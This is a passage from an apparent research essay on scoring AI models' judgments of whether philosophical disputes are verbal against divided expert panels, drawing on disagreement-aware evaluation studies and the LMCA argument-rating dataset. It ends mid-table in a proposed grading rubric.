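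It also helps to score disputed questions separately from agreed ones. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) did this in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, using 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. They scored models against the majority answer on questions where annotators mostly agreed, and on the others by the distance from the share of annotators giving each answer. The 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 were equally good at recognising political posts. On whether a post was intolerant, a disputed question, the smaller version did better, with a Brier score of 0.17 against 0.31. A single average would have hidden this difference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed no such consistent pattern, so the result doesn't show that smaller models are generally better on disputed questions.

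A verbalness benchmark could split its items in the same way. It should also publish the scores of two baselines, one that gives every answer an equal share and one that always forecasts the average shares over all items. If a model doesn't beat the second baseline, its score is no evidence that it can judge particular disputes.

### How far to trust a panel of ten

A panel is a sample, so a different ten philosophers would give different shares. If half of all relevant experts would choose "partly verbal", the share in a random panel of ten has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16. An observed share of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a true share from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 experts.

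This error is large compared with the distances in the table. Suppose the true shares among experts are exactly (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and a model forecasts them perfectly. Its expected squared distance from a random panel of ten is

(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.062

which is worse than the 0.047 that the evenly spread answer got in the table. On one item, then, the difference between perfect knowledge and none can disappear into sampling error. Over many items it reappears, because sampling error adds the same expected amount to every model's squared distance. If panels were drawn repeatedly from this population, the evenly spread answer would average 0.109 and the perfect forecast 0.062.

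Minority views are the hardest to measure. If one expert in ten holds a view, a random panel of ten has about a 35% chance of including nobody who holds it. In Kohli's experiments, labels from about ten people per item gave most of the improvement in KL divergence, but entropy correlation needed 20 to 50 people because it depends more on the less popular labels. Those figures are for training data. A test panel for verbalness might need different numbers, but it would have the same difficulty with rare answers.

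One way to judge a model's distance from human annotators is to compare it with the distance between two groups of those annotators. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) repeatedly split its human annotators in two. On its more detailed set of labels, the halves differed by 0.45 in total variation, which is half the Manhattan distance. A combination of several models differed from the humans by 0.49, which is nearly as close as the halves were to each other. Individual models differed from the humans by 0.57 to 0.59, and a randomised baseline by 0.75.

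This yardstick would be lenient for a panel of ten, because each half would have only five members and the halves would differ a lot by chance. These calculations also don't account for bias in who joins the panel. If most of the ten work on metaphysics and dislike Hirsch's view that some of its disputes are verbal, adding ninety more people like them would make the shares more precise without correcting the bias.

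### The Learning with Disagreements competition

Researchers have already run competitions on predicting the spread of human judgments, though not on verbal disputes. In the third edition of Learning with Disagreements, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 15 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets:

- 7,036 short exchanges, rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6.
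- 18,778 pairs of a social media post and a reply in nine languages, with a yes-or-no judgment of whether the reply is ironic.
- 500 pairs of questions, rated from −5 to 5 for how closely one paraphrases the other.
- The 500 natural language inference items from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study of annotation errors, in which annotators could choose more than one label.

In the soft evaluation, each team predicted the share of annotators who chose each label. Earlier editions had used cross-entropy. The organisers replaced it after an analysis found that it behaves counterintuitively, and chose Manhattan distance for the unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales. The table gives the best result on each dataset beside two baselines, one that always predicts the most frequent distribution in the training data and one that guesses at random:

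| Dataset | Distance | Best team | Most frequent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Irony | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Paraphrase | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Inference | Manhattan, averaged over labels | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

The best systems learned something about where people disagree, though the gain was smallest for irony. With only two labels, a Manhattan distance of 0.422 means the best team missed the share of people who saw irony by an average of 21 percentage points, while the most-frequent baseline missed it by 26. But each reply had only about five annotators. If people in general were evenly split over a reply, even a perfect forecast would miss the share among five of them by 19 points on average. So some of the remaining error is probably noise in the labels, and panels judging verbalness would have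 the same problem.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model that received examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Like the other two leading systems, it predicted individual annotators first and combined the predictions into shares. A smaller model, twinhter, got the best scores on the two 500-item datasets. *BoN Appetit* reports that averaging several predictions from a language model reliably helped, but trying to select the best one did not, although that works in mathematics. This makes sense if there is no single correct line of reasoning to select. However, all the teams had training data from the same annotators, and nobody has comparable data for verbalness.

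Leonardelli and colleagues regard the Wasserstein distance as a more faithful measure for rating scales, because it penalizes a prediction less the closer it is to the right rating. They also warn that its maximum depends on the dataset, so scores on different scales aren't comparable. For example, the best sarcasm score is worse than the best paraphrase score as a fraction of scale length (0.15 against 0.10, where lower is better), although the raw scores rank them the other way. They conclude that evaluating ordinal judgments still needs more thought.

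One of their examples shows why. Four annotators rated how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" paraphrases "Have you ever seen an alien?", and they gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. A model that is certain of 1, which is near the average but not near any annotator's rating, has a Wasserstein distance of 3.25, and so does a model that is certain of 4, one annotator's rating. The same problem arose with Ines and Paul on a shorter scale.

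### When an expert would accept more than one label

The scores so far assume that each expert's vote captures everything the expert thinks about the labels. But an expert who has to choose one label may consider another equally defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this "rating indeterminacy". They studied how to find the model judge that best stands in for human raters, where a model judge rates other models' answers for qualities such as toxicity or factual consistency.

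They distinguish a forced choice, in which the rater must pick one label, from a response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable. They prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the task has a separate option for every possible set.

In the chess panel, the six experts who used the broad criterion split evenly between "wholly verbal" and "partly verbal". Their votes don't show whether each of them firmly rejected the other label or accepted both and picked one more or less arbitrarily. If they rejected the other label, a model that answers "partly verbal" agrees with half the panel. If they accepted both, "wholly verbal" would be acceptable to 60% of the panel, "partly verbal" to 80% and "substantive" to 20%, so the same answer agrees with most of the panel. These figures add up to more than 100% because experts can accept several labels.

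Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets, mainly because people and models differ in which label they pick when several seem reasonable. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked second from last when scored against forced choices.

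These results depend partly on simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers constructed the human response sets by varying how often someone who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The experiments show how badly forced choices can mislead, but not how often they do in practice.

They first recommend telling raters what to do when several labels seem reasonable, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe". "Partly verbal" would be the wrong label for this, because an expert torn between "wholly verbal" and "substantive" may think the dispute has only one source without knowing which. Three labels allow seven possible response sets, so the simplest solution is for experts to tick every label they would defend and then mark the one they prefer. The ticks would provide a separate target for each label, and the preferred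 labels would still provide a soft label.

When only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the human shares to the model's probabilities often works best. This gives the same ranking as cross-entropy, so they in effect recommend the measure that the competition's organisers dropped. Guerdan and colleagues wanted to choose a judge to use later for filtering or counting outputs, while the organisers wanted a distance that behaves sensibly. For a ten-person panel, the problem with zero probabilities is a good reason not to rely on cross-entropy alone.

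### Forecasting experts and diagnosing disputes

The main objection to scoring verdicts against a soft label is that a model could match the panel's shares by predicting what philosophers tend to think, without being able to tell whether a dispute is verbal. This objection is hard to answer for famous disputes. If asked about free will in general, a model could forecast a divided panel from the fact that Chalmers, Balaguer, and Caruso and Morris have published different diagnoses, without diagnosing the dispute itself.

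Invented items make recall less useful. To forecast the chess panel, a model would need to identify both of Ana and Ben's disagreements and the missing detail about how they use "sport". A model that beats the constant forecast on many new invented items must be responding to features that influence experts. Those are mostly the features that belong in a good diagnosis, so success is some evidence of diagnostic skill. But a model could also learn that certain phrases tend to divide philosophers, and it could predict a common mistake as accurately as a sound judgment.

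The objection therefore succeeds against treating a small distance as proof that a model can diagnose disputes. It doesn't make the distance useless, provided the benchmark asks for two different things:

| | Question for the model | What to score it against |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What share of these experts would choose each label? | The panel's shares |
| Credence | Under the broad criterion, how likely is each label to be correct? | The correct label, on items where the criterion and the description settle it |

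A credence is the model's own degree of belief, so it can differ sharply from the forecast without inconsistency. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "wholly verbal" and 0.1 to "partly verbal" for the chess dispute, because it thinks the disagreement about physical demands fails Chalmers's working test. It also forecasts that only three experts in ten will agree. Its forecast has a squared distance of 0 from the panel's shares, but a grader who compared its credence with those shares would give it 0.56, penalizing the model for holding its own view.

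The same credence would score 0.02 on the specified item about Lena and Tomas if "wholly verbal" is the correct label, as it appears to be under the broad criterion. With enough settled items, a grader could also check calibration by testing, for example, whether about 80% of the labels the model gives a credence of 0.8 are correct.

Researchers sometimes confuse the probability that a label is correct with the share of people who choose it. Kohli notes that the standard measure of calibration error compares a model's confidence with the majority label, which is treated as correct by definition. If 62% of people choose a label and the model gives it a probability of 0.62, the model scores as underconfident, even though it predicted the share exactly.

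How researchers obtain the probabilities matters too. Ruiz and colleagues asked each model the same question five times and averaged the answers, and Guerdan and colleagues sampled each judge ten times. The result is a forecast or a credence only if one assumes that a model's answers vary from run to run in the same way that answers vary from person to person. A model might answer "wholly verbal" every time and still predict, if asked, that most experts would disagree. For verbalness, it is safer to ask the model explicitly for both its forecast and its credence.

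Experts also have credences, which their votes don't show. Gruber and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within a single annotator from variation across annotators, and they caution that people are not naturally equipped to give labels as probabilities. Still, recording each expert's confidence could show whether a divided panel is hesitant or firm. A model could forecast those confidence levels too, and a grader could score the forecast against the recorded figures.

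However, averaging the experts' credences doesn't establish the correct answer any more than counting their votes does. In the dispute over whether mice are conscious, a grader can score the model's forecast of how the experts divide, but has no correct label to score the model's credence against.

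## Scoring a verdict against each expert's own standard

A soft label records how many experts chose each verdict, but not which standard they applied. In the invented panel on chess, two of the ten experts answered "substantive". That share of 0.2 doesn't show that both used the narrow criterion, and a model could predict it without detecting that the two criteria can give different answers.

### Perspectivism

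Perspectivism is the view that annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong, and that merging their labels into one therefore erases legitimate points of view. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons to distrust majority voting. If an object is hard to classify, most raters may misjudge it while a few real experts get it right. And if raters differ in outlook, a system trained on the majority's labels presents one group's opinion as the truth. Basile and colleagues think these problems matter even for judgments that people regard as objective, and they cite a kappa of only 0.25 for agreement on grading ovarian cancer slides.

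They distinguish weak perspectivists, who collect many labels for each object but then reduce them to one by discussion or a weighted vote, from strong perspectivists, who keep all the labels while they train and test a model. A weak perspectivist could consult all ten experts about chess and still publish "partly verbal" as the gold label. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) defines the terms differently. It counts preserving the separate labels as weak perspectivism, and using the disagreement in training, evaluation and explanation as strong.

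Under the strong version, researchers need more raters and can't evaluate a model against a single truth. Basile and colleagues also list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, so researchers who keep every label will keep some mistakes too.

### Individuals, groups and criteria

A model can try to reproduce the verdicts of one expert, of a group of experts, or of anyone who applies a stated criterion.

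Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people which values, such as humility or equality, social media posts expressed. People often disagreed, so the researchers adapted a language model's predictions to each person, using a few of that person's ratings. These predictions correlated with the person's other ratings 66% more strongly than different people's ratings correlated with each other. To predict in the same way whether a philosopher would call a dispute verbal, a researcher would need a set of that philosopher's verdicts. Even then, a model might predict Balaguer's verdicts accurately only because he often calls disputes semantic, without having learned his reasons.

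Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, used combinations of social attributes, including education, politics and age, to predict individual judgments of hate speech. Their model had an F1 score of 0.725, where 1 is perfect. A model with a separate output for each annotator but no social information scored 0.608, partly because many annotators had supplied only about 20 labels. Philosophers could be grouped by specialism or school, but these groupings are poor guides to the criterion each philosopher uses. One follower of Williamson might apply the narrow criterion to Ines and Paul's dispute about Henry and the barn, while another applies the broad one.

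A stated criterion requires no earlier labels and works for experts the model has never encountered. The closest published test is a part of *MoReBench* (2025) with 150 moral scenarios, split equally among five ethical theories. For each scenario, experts wrote marking criteria based solely on the assigned theory. The models tested, from 2025, favoured some theories over others, particularly Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that even some smaller models reason well about morality under better elicitation, so the prompts may explain part of the weakness. Still, a model that applies the broad criterion well may apply the narrow one badly, so a benchmark should report a score for each.

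### Asking for a conditional diagnosis

A conditional diagnosis is a verdict under a stated criterion. For the dispute between Ana and Ben about whether chess is a sport, the questions could read:

> 1. Suppose a dispute is wholly verbal if it arises entirely from a disagreement about what a word means, partly verbal if it also arises from some other disagreement, and substantive otherwise. What share of experts applying this test would choose each label?
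> 2. Suppose instead that a dispute is wholly verbal if the parties express different propositions and agree on whether each is true, partly verbal if they express different propositions and disagree about at least one, and substantive if one asserts the same proposition that the other denies. What share of experts applying this test would choose each label?

Among the six experts who used the broad criterion, the shares answering "wholly verbal", "partly verbal" and "substantive" were (0.5, 0.5, 0). Among the four who used the narrow criterion, they were (0, 0.5, 0.5). The table gives the Manhattan distances for four possible models. The weighted average weights each group by its size. The last column gives the distance between the model's two answers, combined in the same proportions, and the whole panel's shares.

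| Model's answers | Broad group | Narrow group | Weighted average | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right shares for each criterion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The panel's pooled shares (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for both | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| The right shares, but with the criteria swapped | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Certain of "partly verbal" for both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The pooled answer matches the panel's pooled shares exactly, but its average distance from the two groups is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The model that confuses the criteria is only 0.2 from the pooled shares, but it is as far from each group as a model that always answers "partly verbal" with certainty.

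The difference is larger for the panel that splits five to five over Ines and Paul because its members use two different criteria. A model that forecasts an even split between "wholly verbal" and "substantive" has a distance of 0 from the panel as a whole but 1.0 from each group. If the model instead gives each group's own answer, its distance from both groups is 0.

The weighted average can hide a failure on a minority standard. Suppose nine experts use the broad criterion on Ines and Paul and one uses the narrow criterion. A model that always answers "wholly verbal" has a distance of 0 on the broad criterion and 2 on the narrow one, so its weighted average is 0.2. Weighting the two criteria equally gives 1.0. A benchmark should therefore publish the distance for each criterion.

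Dividing a panel also increases sampling error. For an evenly divided label, the standard error is 0.16 in a panel of ten, 0.20 in a group of six and 0.25 in a group of four. Researchers could divide the narrow group again by how its members read Ana and Ben, but each half would contain only two people. It would be better to ask the model what the narrow criterion implies if Ana and Ben both use "sport" in its ordinary sense, and what it implies if each uses a personal definition. The correct answers are "substantive" and "partly verbal", and a grader can check them without counting votes.

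### Differences of outlook and difficult cases

Predicting individual verdicts works only if the individuals are reasonably consistent. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied a task in which people often aren't. Crowd workers read two neighbouring sentences and identified the unstated relation between them, such as cause or contrast, by choosing a connecting phrase. Each item had about ten labels. The researchers trained several models, using 5 broad categories of relation and then 17 finer ones:

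| Model trained on | Individual labels correct, 5 categories | Individual labels correct, 17 categories | Manhattan distance from shares, 5 categories | Manhattan distance from shares, 17 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker's own labels | 84% | 44% | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| The share of workers choosing each label | 46% | 29% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| The majority label | 44% | 28% | 0.57 | 1.13 |

With 5 categories, the model trained on each worker's labels was best at predicting both individual labels and the shares. With 17, it was still best at predicting individual labels, though it got fewer than half of them right, and it was worst at predicting the shares. A second annotator-specific model got only 34% of individual labels right with 5 categories and 10% with 17. Yung and colleagues conclude that training on shares is more reliable when the categories are fine-grained.

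They attribute the trouble largely to the difficulty of the task, which makes workers inconsistent. Their breakdown of 300 labels supports this only in part. Ambiguity in the text explained 31% of the labels, about twice the share explained by difficulty, such as complex sentences or subtle cues (15%). In another 35%, the worker agreed with at least one of two others. The remaining labels were errors (11%) or resulted from the design of the task (8%).

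The results for individual workers are more persuasive. The model learned one worker's preference for relations of comparison and another's preference for cause. Two others often chose "no relation", apparently when unsure, and the model could not predict when they would.

Verbalness probably involves both kinds of disagreement. An expert's choice of criterion resembles a stable preference. Someone who thinks a verbal dispute requires two different propositions will presumably say the same about the deferential squirrel case as about Ines and Paul. But applying a criterion can be difficult. An expert might decide that the disagreement about physical demands is part of the chess dispute, then decide the opposite about a similar item a month later. Experts could also choose "partly verbal" when unsure, as the workers chose "no relation". So it makes sense to ask for a diagnosis under each criterion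 and score it against the shares of each verdict among the experts who use that criterion, without trying to predict each person's vote.

Asking experts about the same items twice would test this. If experts who use the same criterion repeat their own verdicts but disagree with each other, modelling individual experts may be worthwhile. If their verdicts change, the share of experts giving each verdict is the safer target.

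Testing whether a model can recognise why experts disagree would also help. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, distinguish ambiguous inputs, which lack information needed for a judgment, from polyphonic ones, which allow several valid views even when the meaning is clear. The chess item is ambiguous about how Ana and Ben intend to use "sport", and it is also polyphonic under the broad criterion. None of the 64 papers that Khurana and colleagues examined explicitly tested whether a model could tell the two kinds of input apart.

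### Predicting individual annotators in the shared task

The Learning with Disagreements competition in 2025 also had a perspectivist track, in which teams predicted how particular annotators had labelled each item. Leonardelli and colleagues scored irony and inference by the rate of wrong labels, and sarcasm and paraphrase by the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a fraction of the scale. Lower scores are better:

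| Dataset | Annotators | Best system | Always predicting the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Only the overall winner did significantly better than the simple baseline on irony. The organisers suggest that the large number of annotators may explain this. But the sarcasm dataset had more annotators and far fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with 186 for irony), and four systems beat the baseline there. Judgments of irony may themselves be harder to predict.

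The largest gains were on the two datasets with four annotators, who had explained every label. The three leading systems all used these explanations. This is encouraging for verbalness, since philosophers can usually explain their diagnoses. However, a benchmark must not show the model an expert's explanation of the verdict it has to predict, because the explanation would often reveal that verdict.

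Examples of each annotator's earlier labels helped the winning system greatly, while demographic information hardly helped. An expert's diagnoses of other disputes may likewise predict their verdict better than their age or nationality does. But every annotator in the test had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether the systems could predict a new person's labels.

Error rates for individual labels also give no credit for capturing the difference between the criteria, whereas the distances from each group's shares do. On the chess item, a model that predicts "partly verbal" for everyone is right about five experts out of ten. Giving the model each expert's criterion doesn't improve this, because both groups split evenly. If it were also given each expert's reading of Ana and Ben, it could predict all four narrow verdicts and get seven right.

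Experts with unusual standards may be especially hard to predict. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. The researchers did not ask language models to predict the labels directly, so their result may not apply to a model whose instructions include the minority's criterion.

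### Does this make verbalness relative to the observer?

Experts who use different criteria are answering different questions, so this method can accept both "wholly verbal" and "substantive" for the same dispute without making verbalness depend on who is judging. A tomato is a fruit in the botanist's sense and a vegetable in the cook's, and both statements are true whoever makes them. Similarly, whether Ines and Paul's dispute is verbal under the narrow criterion does not depend on which criterion an observer prefers.

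Experts who share the broad criterion may still disagree about whether a dispute is pointless, which makes relativism harder to avoid in their case. So Chalmers allows that whether a dispute is verbal may depend on a person's values if epistemic values aren't objective, though he is strongly inclined to reject that kind of relativism.

Suppose one expert thinks it valuable in itself to know whether Henry has knowledge, even after learning everything else about his belief. To this expert, Ines and Paul's dispute isn't pointless. A benchmark question can specify the broad criterion and the assumption that nothing further about Henry is worth knowing. The question can then be answered without deciding whether epistemic value is relative. But the answer won't establish whether the dispute is verbal without qualification, which many users will want to know.

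### Can a model imitate a school without understanding it?

A model may be unable to apply Chalmers's criterion and still repeat, from its training data, that his followers call certain disputes verbal. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), researchers prompted models to impersonate physicists and philosophers of science, then compared the answers with a survey of 535 real ones. A close match on such a test would show that a model has learned which opinions tend to go together, but not that it could use them to judge an unfamiliar case. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), which describes the runner-up in the shared task, reports that models can mimic annotators in some detail but may miss differences that nobody has stated openly.

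One way to detect imitation is to change what the labels mean. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) reassigns label definitions to test whether a model follows them or relies on what it already associates with the names. A verbalness test could call the criteria A and B, then swap their definitions. A model that understands them should swap its verdicts on Ines and Paul. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), performance fell significantly when researchers swapped or corrupted the definitions. This suggests that models use definitions, although a model that was merely confused would also perform worse.

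An invented criterion is a harder test. Suppose a dispute counts as verbal if and only if one party would concede after reading a good dictionary. The deferential squirrel dispute is verbal by this standard. Now suppose two philosophers each give "know" their own technical definition and agree on everything else. Their dispute is verbal under both the broad and the narrow criterion, but not under the dictionary criterion, because neither cares what the dictionary says. No school holds the dictionary criterion, so a model can't pass by repeating a school's verdicts. Passing would still not show that the model could judge which criterion is worth using.

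### What if a standard is simply mistaken?

The score should exclude some standards. An expert might call every dispute about a definition verbal, or every dispute that makes people angry substantive. Predicting this expert's verdicts accurately wouldn't show an ability to tell which disputes are verbal.

A benchmark could use only criteria that classify a few clear cases correctly. A criterion should classify James's original squirrel dispute as verbal, and the dispute over whether O.J. Simpson slashed his ex-wife's neck as substantive. The broad and narrow criteria both pass, but the rule about anger fails if the argument about the squirrel becomes heated enough.

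Experts can also misapply a sound criterion. If an expert uses the narrow criterion, reads Ana and Ben as sharing the ordinary meaning of "sport", and still answers "partly verbal", the label contradicts the expert's own account. The researcher should ask the expert about the label before scoring a model against it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that when a model's answer differs from the reference label, the fault may lie with the model, the written rules or the label. A grader who has a record of the expert's criterion and reading is more likely to find out which is at fault.

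## Scoring the reasoning behind a diagnosis

A model can reach the most popular verdict by guessing, by recalling what philosophers have published, or by working out what the parties disagree about. A score for the verdict alone doesn't distinguish between these. A grader could do so by scoring the model's reasons, but those scores would mean little if graders who disagree about the verdict also disagreed about how good the reasons are. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can often agree about an argument without agreeing about its conclusion.

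### Why arguments may be easier to rate than conclusions

Cooper and colleagues are interested in what they call conceptual questions. These have no accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments. Free will is one of their examples. Their approach rests on two premises, the first of which has three parts:

1. People can evaluate arguments about conceptual questions.
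   - Evaluating an argument is easier and less contentious than evaluating a conclusion.
   - It is easier still when the argument comes with the claims and earlier arguments it responds to.
   - It is sometimes easier to rate one quality of an argument at a time than to rate the whole.
2. Evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. Bob objects that the theory fails when amounts of welfare are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob's objection is sensible, and that it would be almost irrelevant if Alice had said she was discussing only finite cases.

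Cooper and colleagues admit that their first premise is hard to justify theoretically. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, yet both sides of a debate often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mainly teach arguments. This supports the premise only to a limited extent, because two people can agree that an argument is important but disagree about whether it works. Drucker and Mahowald's raters, for instance, often disagreed about whether a counterexample refuted a definition.

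The claim about context is more convincing. An expert who knows what Ana and Ben each mean by "sport" has to guess less when judging an argument about their dispute. A verbalness benchmark doesn't need the last premise. Even if better arguments never brought experts closer to one verdict on mice and consciousness, a reader could still check each step of a well-argued diagnosis, which is impossible with a bare label.

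### The LMCA dataset

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset, later named Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), to measure how well models judge arguments. Each entry has a position, a short text defending a view, and a critique of it. People and a model both rate the critique, and the model's score depends on how close its ratings are to theirs. The first version had 442 positions and 951 critiques, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques.

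Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down what it argues |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
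| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

One position is that this argument derives an "ought" from purely descriptive premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes. Another critique is that the second premise is normative, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques have the same conclusion, that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought", so the raters were clearly responding to the reasons.

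Raters often can't tell whether a critique is central but weak or strong but peripheral. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails a criterion that turns out to be unimportant. Raters could read this as a weak attack on the central claim that approval voting is a good system, or as a strong attack on the peripheral claim that it meets the criterion. One rater might record a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.2, and another the reverse. They differ by 0.8 on each dimension, but both get a product of 0.2, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product, both between raters and between people and models.

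### Two ways to compare a model with the raters

The weighted pairwise ranking error looks only at overall scores. Take two critiques of the same position, and let the human ratings be r₁ and r₂, with r₁ higher. The model's loss on the pair is:

- 0 if it also rates the first critique higher
- r₁ − r₂ if it rates the second higher
- (r₁ − r₂) / 2 if it rates them equally

The losses are averaged within each position and then across positions. Reversing the order of two critiques that a person rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise. In the first version of LMCA, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest error of the models tested, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

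The custom weighted loss uses every dimension. Writing Δ for the difference between the human and the model's rating, and "str × cen" for the product of strength and centrality, it is:

0.5 |Δoverall| + 0.2 |Δ(str × cen)| + 0.1 |Δclarity| + 0.1 |Δcorrectness| + 0.05 |Δdead weight| + 0.05 |Δsingle issue|

If the human's clarity rating is below 0.5, the loss is just 0.5 |Δoverall| + 0.5 |Δclarity|, because someone who can't understand a critique can't reliably rate its strength.

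Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the poor critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument an overall score of 0.9, a strength of 0.9 and a correctness of 1. The lead rater, Emery Cooper, gave it 0 on all three. They agreed on everything else, including a centrality of 1, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The ranking error would reflect only part of this mistake. If Opus 4 had given the good critique 0.95, it would have ranked the two correctly and its ranking error would have been zero.

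### How far discussion brought the raters together

Cooper and colleagues tested their first premise on a random subset of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique, not just because others disagreed.

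On the custom weighted loss, each rater's average distance from the final average was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion, and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's distance was 0.169, which is larger than any rater's even before the discussion. That is the fairer comparison, because GPT-5 took no part in the discussion. The raters do have a small advantage, though, because the final average includes their own final scores.

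Some of the improvement came without discussion. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges as she rechecked, but felt that they added little beyond the benefit of a second look.

Large initial disagreements most often came from different interpretations of the texts and different views about how much detail a critique needs. Raters narrowed nearly all of these disagreements to 0.3 or less. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. The first premise predicts this, but it is a single critique, and its raters had spent hours working out shared standards.

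Three disagreements stayed large. In one, raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

Another case concerned an intuition pump, an example meant to prompt an intuitive judgment. The position is that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Its objection is that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78. An expert on verbal disputes might suspect that the dispute is about the word "free", since both sides can agree that neither person can walk and that a government caused this in only one case.

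The last disagreement was over how far a critique was "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position it criticized would obviously have known the point. The position was that the state should make every district's ethnic proportions match the country's, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The critique's overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

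### The 2026 version

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger LMCA with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the current score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a model with ideal judgment would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

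The newest scores Cooper and colleagues report are for the whole index, a weighted average of LMCA (60%), a consistency benchmark called ACCoRD (20%) and a test of decision theory (20%). As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. The index's estimated ceiling is about 91, based on ceilings of 85 for LMCA and 100 for the other two. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores are also well below that benchmark's ceiling, and they loosely expect models to start approaching that ceiling around August 2027.

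### A proposed rubric for verbalness

LMCA contains critiques of positions, not diagnoses of disputes, and no published rubric appears to cover the latter. The following one is a proposal. It turns the method of elimination into seven criteria, each worth up to two points, with one point for a partial success:

| Criterion | Two points | No points |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed word | Names the word the dispute may turn on | Names no word, or an irrelevant one |
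| Parties | Says what each party means and marks any assumption | Discusses the topic in general, or contradicts the item |
| Candidate residual disagreement | States a specific question, without the disputed word, that the parties might still dispute | Mentions only a "deeper" disagreement, or reuses the word |
| Second check | Gives a reason to think the parties understand that question in the same way | Does not consider whether they do |
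| Vocabulary exhaustion | Considers whether the parties have run out of words for a basic concept, and gives a reason | Ignores the possibility |
| Criterion for verbalness | States the test it applies | Leaves the test unstated |
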